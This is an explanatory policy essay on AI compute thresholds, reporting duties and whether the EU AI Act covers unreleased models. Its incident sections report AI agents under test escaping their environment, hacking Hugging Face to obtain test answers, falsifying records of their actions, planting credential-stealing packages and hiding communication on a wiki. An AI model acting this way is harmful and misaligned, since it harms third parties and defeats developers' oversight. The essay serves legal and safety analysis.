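C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the European threshold but only 36% of the American one. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from their hardware. Training the example model would take about 84 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

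The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### Later training by the same developer

A developer cannot avoid a threshold in any of the four jurisdictions by stopping the main training run just short of it and improving the model afterwards. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier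 model, and ignoring the second figure would be a breach.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. A provider that starts below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's total computing and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's abilities, with several exceptions.

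| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Training a "parent" model that the developer uses for distillation |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the provider | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training existing models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Failed experiments, and training the auxiliary models that score answers |

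### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computing. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above is the teacher, and the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold.

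The EU total may still be higher. If the teacher model generated 5 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. But if the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's exception would apply and the total would be 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission made this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is a fair reason, but the exception gives developers near the threshold a way to get under it. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations that trained the teacher need not count in either case.

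New York's frontier AI law originally covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but an amendment in March 2026 removed the clause, mostly to bring the law into line with California's. California's definition mentions neither training the teacher model nor generating data with it. The teacher's training almost certainly does not count toward California's computing threshold, and it is uncertain whether generating the data does.

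New York's omission is deliberate, since the legislature had a rule on distillation and repealed it. In the EU, the exception comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines rather than from the Act. The Commission has left itself room to change the list as technology evolves, so it could start counting some of the teacher model's training compute without new legislation. It would have to decide how much to count, because one teacher model can be used to train hundreds of student models.

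### Heavy computing at the time of use

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a question many times and choosing the best attempt. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10^18 operations for a single question. None of this computing counts towards a threshold, because the state laws refer to computing that a developer uses to train a model, and a recital in the EU Act refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment".

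Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that thresholds based on training compute leave out an entire class of capable systems. For example, an ability that would normally require 10^26 operations of training might require only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference with computing used when the model runs. This ratio is hypothetical and surely varies from task to task. The gap matters only for models below a threshold, because the duties apply to any model above it regardless of how much computing its users consume.

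Ansari calls computing power at the time of use the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least. Under the five questions, the gap comes from an under-inclusive rule, at least until somebody exploits it. The thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and that purpose covers a model that becomes dangerous when given enough computing power at the time of use. There is arguably also a lacuna, because none of the threshold rules Ansari reviews imposes a duty on running a model, as opposed to training one.

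This gap would be hard to fill. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, and finds that fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial use. But the finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too sophisticated. None of the twenty would be adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Some have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who carry out training runs, and the companies could do the same for customers who run models. But a training run is one large job for an identifiable customer, while ordinary use consists of huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring those intrudes more on privacy.

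### Modification by another company

Many developers publish their models' weights, so other companies can download and retrain the models. The EU Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the retrained model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission treats the company as the provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

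The Commission made the test relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more computing than retraining a small one. With a very large model like the one in the example, a company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify it, which is more than the Act's threshold for an entire model, and still not become its provider under the test.

There also seems to be a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the second company does not count as the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first company is responsible only for the smaller model it released. It would be harder for the two companies to arrange this between themselves,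 because the Commission treats work done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. The one-third figure is also only a guide to whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could decide that this one did.

California's law is less ambiguous. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the developer's own computing must exceed 10^26 operations. The law doesn't cover a company that uses 10^24 operations to retrain somebody else's frontier model, even if the company removes all of the model's safeguards.

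The Illinois wording is less clear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. Those specifications include the original training run, so the computing power used to train a model arguably also counts toward a company that later modifies it. A Senate amendment would have settled the matter by covering an unaffiliated company only if it met the definition with respect to its own modified version. The final text has no such clause. Legislators may have thought it unnecessary or disagreed with it, so the rule's scope is uncertain. The Act does define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which should stop several companies from dividing up a training run to keep each share below the threshold.

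### Companies with little revenue

Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion of it on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and has sales of $100 million. It is a frontier developer in all three states and must report serious incidents, but it is not a large frontier developer, so it has no duty to publish a safety framework. Money from investors is not revenue, and the investors' own revenue counts only if they are affiliates, meaning that they control the start-up, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

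A rich company therefore cannot stay under the revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. It is less clear whether a minority investor's revenue counts, because lawmakers in California and Illinois did not define how large a stake amounts to control. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028.

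California's legislators plainly meant to omit smaller companies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, to address opponents' concerns. In the law's findings, they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but acknowledged that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

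But the start-up in the example is not behind the frontier. The law also instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the term "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. A company that has raised $5 billion is well resourced by any ordinary standard. Revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where companies spend heavily for years before they sell much, so the rule is under-inclusive for such companies.

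Other drafts have measured spending instead. New York's law originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models and at least $5 million on one of them. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with the revenue test. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill dated July 2026, combines the two. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, a "large" developer would need $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. This would cover the start-up in the example, but not one that hadn't sold anything yet. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, another House bill, would keep the $500 million revenue test.

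### Avoidance and ordinary progress

No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below one of these thresholds on purpose. Ansari lists four ways to do so that other researchers had identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing when the model is run. Some of these would fail in the EU, which counts the computing that went into reused weights. Developers also have good commercial reasons to do all four, apart from avoiding regulation. For example, they distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they let models reason for longer because this improves the answers.

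The absence of known cases is fairly weak evidence, since developers seldom publish their training compute. Nvidia's A800 was easy to recognize as a loophole because anyone could compare its specifications with the published limits. An AI developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could keep both the figure and its reason for stopping secret. The leading developers probably have little to gain from staying under the threshold, because the law already covers some of their models and they would lose more by falling behind than they would save on compliance. A company training its first very large model might have more reason to try.

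For now, the technical routes are under-inclusive rules or deliberate omissions, and none has been shown to be a loophole in practice. If a developer stopped just short of a threshold to avoid the duties, the same text would contain a loophole.

### Are thresholds still worth having?

Any rule that uses a stand-in will miss some cases, but that alone is not a reason to abandon it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a 55 mph speed limit, which is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", even though some people drive dangerously at 50. Similarly, a developer can work out whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations before spending any money on it, but cannot know in advance whether the model will be "dangerous".

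*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to measure, but is often a poor guide to the many harms that different uses of a model can cause. It favors regulating uses and their effects instead. This makes sense for AI in hiring or lending, where existing regulators know the field and harm depends on the application. It is less convincing for a model that could help build a weapon or that someone could steal before its release, because a rule about uses may come too late. The disagreement is largely about which of these harms a law on frontier models is meant to address.

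Testing models' abilities would be more direct than counting operations, and it would catch a distilled model that matched its teacher. But Wang and colleagues also explain that such tests are unreliable, because a general-purpose model has no single task to test it on and benchmark scores are often a poor guide to performance in real work. The results also arrive after much of the training is over. It therefore seems sensible to use compute to decide which models to examine first, and tests to decide what to do about them. Ansari likewise regards thresholds as a useful first screen that is insufficient on its own.

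The EU Act already allows for something like this. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The Commission could use this power to designate both the distilled student and the model that relies on heavy computing when used. The three states' definitions have no equivalent provision, so they exclude a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations whatever it can do.

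The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated rulemaking. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not. Raising the threshold would spare models that are no longer remarkable, but more small, capable models would then be covered only if the Commission designated them.

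An earlier draft of California's law let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking. Legislators removed this power and instead required the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The agency in charge of Illinois's law will report annually from 2029 and may recommend updates. New York's new AI office has broad power to make rules, including on what developers must report, but an agency cannot ordinarily change a number that the legislature put in the statute.

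The EU mostly needs to use its existing powers, by designating capable models below the threshold and revising its guidelines on distillation and modification. The states would need to amend their laws, ideally to let an agency designate models and to count a developer's spending as well as its revenue. In California, that would mean restoring some of the discretion the legislature removed in 2025.

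## The EU AI Act and models that cause harm before release

On one reading of the EU AI Act, the law doesn't cover a model until its developer releases it, even if its training compute is far above the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This began to matter to more people outside the field in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The European Commission thinks the Act can apply to unreleased models, but several legal experts doubt it, and no court has ruled.

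### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, whose cybersecurity skills it had been testing in-house (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Some of the agents ran on a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

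Saunders gives a timeline in *AIPolitics 25*. The agents first tried to leave their test environment around July 9, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's staff did not notice the signs in their logs until the weekend of July 18. Hugging Face called the FBI before the two companies spoke. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

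The unreleased research model raises a harder legal question than GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI released Sol on July 9, just as the incident was beginning. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, attributes the "broadest confirmed role" to the research model, which was internal-only.

Anthropic and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies in a similar test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

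### What the Act exempts

The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a trained set of weights, from an AI system, which is a working setup built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or an agent. The Act applies to a provider that places a system on the EU market, puts a system into service in the EU, or places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It has no category for putting a *model* into service, and much of the argument about unreleased models comes from that omission.

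Article 2(6) exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody built it and brought it into use. The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, which the Act covers. It suggests borrowing a definition from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research is small-scale work in controlled conditions. A simulation of how a fruit fly walks would probably qualify, but a model that helps a company build its next commercial model would not. The Commission could adopt a broader definition, perhaps to protect very large scientific projects. Either way, the fact that OpenAI calls its unreleased model a "research model" does not settle whether the exemption covers it.

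Article 2(8) matters more for the July incident. It exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, which seems to be exactly what the exemption describes.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out. It is difficult to argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached Hugging Face, because the Act's definition refers to testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Still, the limit on the exemption suggests that lawmakers had in mind tests that stay in the laboratory.

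The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes this exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used *only* for those activities. If a company's engineers used an unreleased model both for experiments and to write code for the company's products, the article might exclude the model, but the recital's version would not. Courts use recitals to interpret EU legislation, but a recital cannot override an article.

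Küsters, the most direct of the critics, argues that the model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) exempts it. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models that are on the market, so there was no clear channel for reporting what Küsters considers the most consequential AI security incident to date. Küsters also thinks the gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. That approach works well for products such as toasters, which rarely hurt anyone before they are sold.

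### Internal use as a form of release

The case for covering unreleased models starts from the observation that a company can use a model without selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways in which the Act might reach a system that a developer uses only in-house:

1. **Putting into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its staff in Paris an unreleased coding agent may therefore have put the agent into service.
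2. **Placing on the market.** This means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's guide to EU product rules treats an activity as commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. On a broad reading, giving a system to one's own employees for their work would count.
3. **Using a system in the EU.** The Act also applies to "deployers" located in the EU, meaning people or organisations that use a system under their own authority. The definition does not exclude a developer's own offices.
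4. **Using a system's output in the EU.** If a developer runs an agent in California and its researchers in Dublin use the results, the Act might apply even though the agent never left California.

Pistillo acknowledges that the second route stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves almost no difference between that term and "putting into service". The first route is more natural because the words "own use" are in the Act.

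All four routes concern AI systems, however, and the duties on reporting and systemic risk apply to models. The second route could extend to models too, but Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive, which relies on Recital 97. When a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as being on the market as well. The argument runs like this:

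1. A developer builds an unreleased model into an agent.
2. It gives the agent to its own staff in the EU, which puts the agent into service.
3. Under Recital 97, the developer has therefore also placed the model on the market.
4. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must fulfil the duties that come with that category.

This argument works fairly well for a model that employees use every day, but less well for one that is still being tested. According to Pistillo, Article 2(8) still exempts whatever happens before a system is first deployed, whether inside or outside the company. The argument would therefore cover OpenAI's unreleased model only if OpenAI was already using it for something beyond the tests, and that use had some connection to the EU. The fact that the agents reached someone else's servers doesn't obviously help the argument, because OpenAI did not supply them to anyone.

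Both sides can also quote Recital 97. One sentence exempts a provider's own model from the duties when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Another provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The second sentence seems to take priority for the most capable models, though the recital then repeats the exclusion for research before release.

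The Commission's guidelines list a model's use in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. In September the Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as market placement, and that it would judge each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He seems right, because a developer planning a test next month cannot tell from that answer whether the Act will apply.

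### Duties that begin before release

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four main duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models and the hardware they run on against cyberattacks.

The Commission told Soares that these obligations run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. This seems to contradict the rule that the Act covers models only once they are on the market. The usual explanation is that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the beginning, but the Commission can't enforce anything until the launch. Similarly, a carmaker has to test a car's brakes before selling the car, even if the regulator doesn't ask for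 the results until afterwards.

This makes sense for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. It doesn't settle how the Act treats a model that OpenAI never meant to release, because the Commission would have no launch to wait for. Pistillo warns against confusing the two situations. The Commission's statement describes how long the duties last for a model the Act covers, while the dispute is about whether the Act covers the model at all.

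The purpose of the duties supports the Commission's position, because they exist to limit risks such as a loss of control over a model, which can happen in a test as easily as after release. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk materializes with "technological availability" and not when the public gets access. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. EU courts consider a provision's purpose, but they also have to give the testing exemption in Article 2(8) some effect. If every test of a very capable model counted as placing it on the market, the exemption would cover little for the companies that run such tests.

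### Why OpenAI probably had to report the July incident

OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it was legally obliged to do so, but their argument requires several steps.

The obligation covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines only for AI systems. Legislators added the rules on models late, after the release of ChatGPT, and did not adapt the definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

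- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Bastians and Herbosch find that only harm to property is plausible in this case. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure as the EU defines it. But "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. OpenAI may therefore have had nothing to report, based on the Act's wording alone.

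The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, meaning that a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The category therefore evidently covers breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights. Bastians and Herbosch also think the breach was clearly serious. About 1,200 agents were involved. Some 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done.

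This is a reasonable purposive interpretation. The reports are meant to tell the AI Office about risks it could not otherwise see, and a definition limited to broken objects would miss many of them. But neither the guidelines nor the Code can bind a court, and a court might decide that the Commission had added a category that the legislators left out.

Bastians and Herbosch accept that the unreleased internal model might not have triggered the reporting obligation by itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and a provider must report an incident even if its model contributed only indirectly. Once Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, the report must include all relevant information, including the role of the internal model, which was chiefly responsible. The dates are slightly awkward for this argument, because the incident began around the day of Sol's release, but the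 agents breached Hugging Face two days later.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines. A provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five days ran from the weekend when OpenAI's staff found the signs in their logs, the initial report was due by about July 24. It has to describe the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

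The reasoning depends on Sol's involvement. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the internal model, the agents could have done the same damage to Hugging Face, but the reasoning would not have brought the incident within the Act. Developers often test their newest models before any version is on the market, so the next incident could easily involve only unreleased models.

The AI Office would also learn only what the developer chose to find out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. (In California, officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not have to be reported at all.)

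### RubyGems and the German wiki

Three other incidents in 2026 show how differently the same duty can work out in practice.

| Incident involving OpenAI's agents | When | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | Spring | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
| RubyGems | May | No |
| Australian government health portal | June | OpenAI had not said as of October |
| Hugging Face | July | Yes |

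RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required.

If that is right, this was a breach rather than a gap, as with chip smuggling, and amending the Act would not cure it.

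OpenAI may have breached its duty to report the RubyGems incident, but the Commission would have to establish several facts before treating this as a definite breach. Whether the duty applied depends on which models the agents used and whether any of them was on the market. It also depends on what the packages did, because a failed attempt to steal credentials may be only a near miss, and the Commission has not clarified whether providers must report those. Bastians and Herbosch think uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report.

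The Commission might find it difficult to impose a fine in any case. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Even for newer models, the Commission's power to impose fines began only after the RubyGems incident, though it could perhaps argue that OpenAI's failure to report continued after the power took effect.

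OpenAI did report the incident with the German wiki, a dormant website where its agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Outside researchers discovered the activity before OpenAI or the AI Office did, and a duty to report does not help much when the developer has not noticed the incident.

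### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models and impose fines. The Act also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, therefore appears to have been mistaken when he told MLex that the Commission cannot restrict a model's availability in Europe. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is of little use if it was never on the market. Requiring better isolation during tests would help more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should specify such measures, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

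By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, explains that these requests concerned copyright, including the summaries of training data that the Act requires, and that a separate set covered security. News reports have sometimes confused the two. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). They covered security, evaluation by outsiders and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

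OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

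Under the reported legal theory, the incidents may amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This could avoid part of the dispute about unreleased models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the Commission could argue that proper risk assessment for those models includes keeping tests of them contained. The theory is less convincing when every model involved in an incident was internal.

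Investigations also need staff. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in the spring. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

### Guidance, a test case or an amendment

The Act's application to unreleased models is a case of uncertain scope under the five questions. A binding rule exists, but people can reasonably disagree about whether its wording covers a model that a developer tests or uses only in-house.

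If the courts eventually accept the critics' reading, the diagnosis will change to an under-inclusive rule, because the rule's purpose covers dangerous models in testing but its wording does not. Lawmakers exempted testing on purpose, which could make the gap a deliberate omission, but they seem to have meant to exempt only laboratory tests, not tests that break into other companies. The exemption excludes real-world testing, and Lagodinsky has said that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be so broad.

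On present evidence, this gap is a lacuna rather than a loophole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had ordinary technical reasons to test their models before release, and none is known to have kept a model in-house to avoid the Act. A company that did so, and relied on the exemption while its staff used the model every day, would be exploiting a loophole.

There are three main ways to remove the uncertainty.

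| Fix | Speed | Certainty | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Commission guidance | Months | Moderate, because courts can disagree | Low if it leaves contained tests alone |
| A test case | Probably years | High, but only on the points the court decides | Little directly, though developers must plan without an answer |
| Amending the exemption | Perhaps a year or more | High if the drafting is good | Low for a reporting duty, much higher for a full repeal |

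The obvious first step is for the Commission to issue guidance on when internal use counts as market placement, whether a near miss is reportable, and whether "serious cybersecurity breach" includes attacks by a model. Developers would have a strong reason to follow it, because only the Commission enforces these rules. Bastians and Herbosch also propose that the AI Office promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, much as aviation regulators protect pilots who report mistakes. That might encourage companies to report incidents involving internal models even where it is unclear whether they must. But guidance can only interpret the Act, so if Article 2(8) does exempt the tests, guidance cannot remove the exemption.

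A court could settle what the exemption means, and the investigations reported in December might lead to a suitable case. A final ruling would probably be slow to arrive. The Commission fined Google over its shopping service in June 2017, and the last appeal ended in September 2024. The Hugging Face incident may also be a poor test case, because judges could decide it on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, without addressing the question about the internal model.

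An amendment would give the clearest answer. The EU can pass one quickly when it wants to. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, took about eight months from proposal to law. But it mostly gave companies more time, and an amendment that put new duties on them might face more resistance.

The effect on research would depend on how much of the exemption legislators removed. Repealing Article 2(8) outright would apply the Act to a great deal of harmless work, including at universities. It could also discourage tests that reveal dangerous abilities, even though Article 55 requires providers to test their models. A narrower amendment could keep the exemption but require providers of frontier models to report any serious incident in which a model under test affected people or computers outside the provider's control. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation,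 where engineers can still fly prototypes even though independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

The Commission should therefore issue guidance now, since this is the usual fix for uncertain scope and takes little effort. It should also propose the narrow amendment without waiting for a judgment. A reporting duty would require almost nothing of developers while their tests stayed contained, and it would apply whether or not any of the models in an incident was already on the market.

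## What American states require developers to report: incidents and internal use

The laws in California, New York and Illinois expressly cover a developer's internal use of its own models, so the main doubt about the EU AI Act does not arise there. Even so, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It fell short because the law's definition of a reportable incident requires, in most cases, that someone has already been harmed.

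### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, lists four kinds:

| What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
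| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

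A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the scale in the second row, in a single incident. To qualify, the risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the death threshold at more than 100, so legislators broadened this part of the law before passing it.

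Oddly, the harm requirement means that if a spy copied a frontier model's complete weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to a death or injury. SB 53's separate whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, but that definition just helps determine which employees the rules protect.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

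The penalty clause in California's SB 53 names only large frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would apparently face no fine under the law for failing to report an incident.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face incident

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions and find each open to doubt.

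**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company. But they could also be seen as using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Some turned out to have falsified records of their actions, which makes deception easier to establish.

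The behavior must occur **outside a test designed to elicit it**. Developers sometimes try to get a model to deceive them, and without this condition they might have to report the results of their own experiments. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the agents would escape and attack a real company. The incident therefore arguably meets this condition, even though it began during a test.

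Arnold and Llerena think **materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to satisfy. An agent that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI also increase the damage it could do. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both, but stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people.

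All three conditions must hold at once. A court might read the law more broadly than the officials did, because SB 53 says courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the officials' reading is reasonable, and developers will probably follow it until a court or the legislature says otherwise.

### A report that requires its own conclusion

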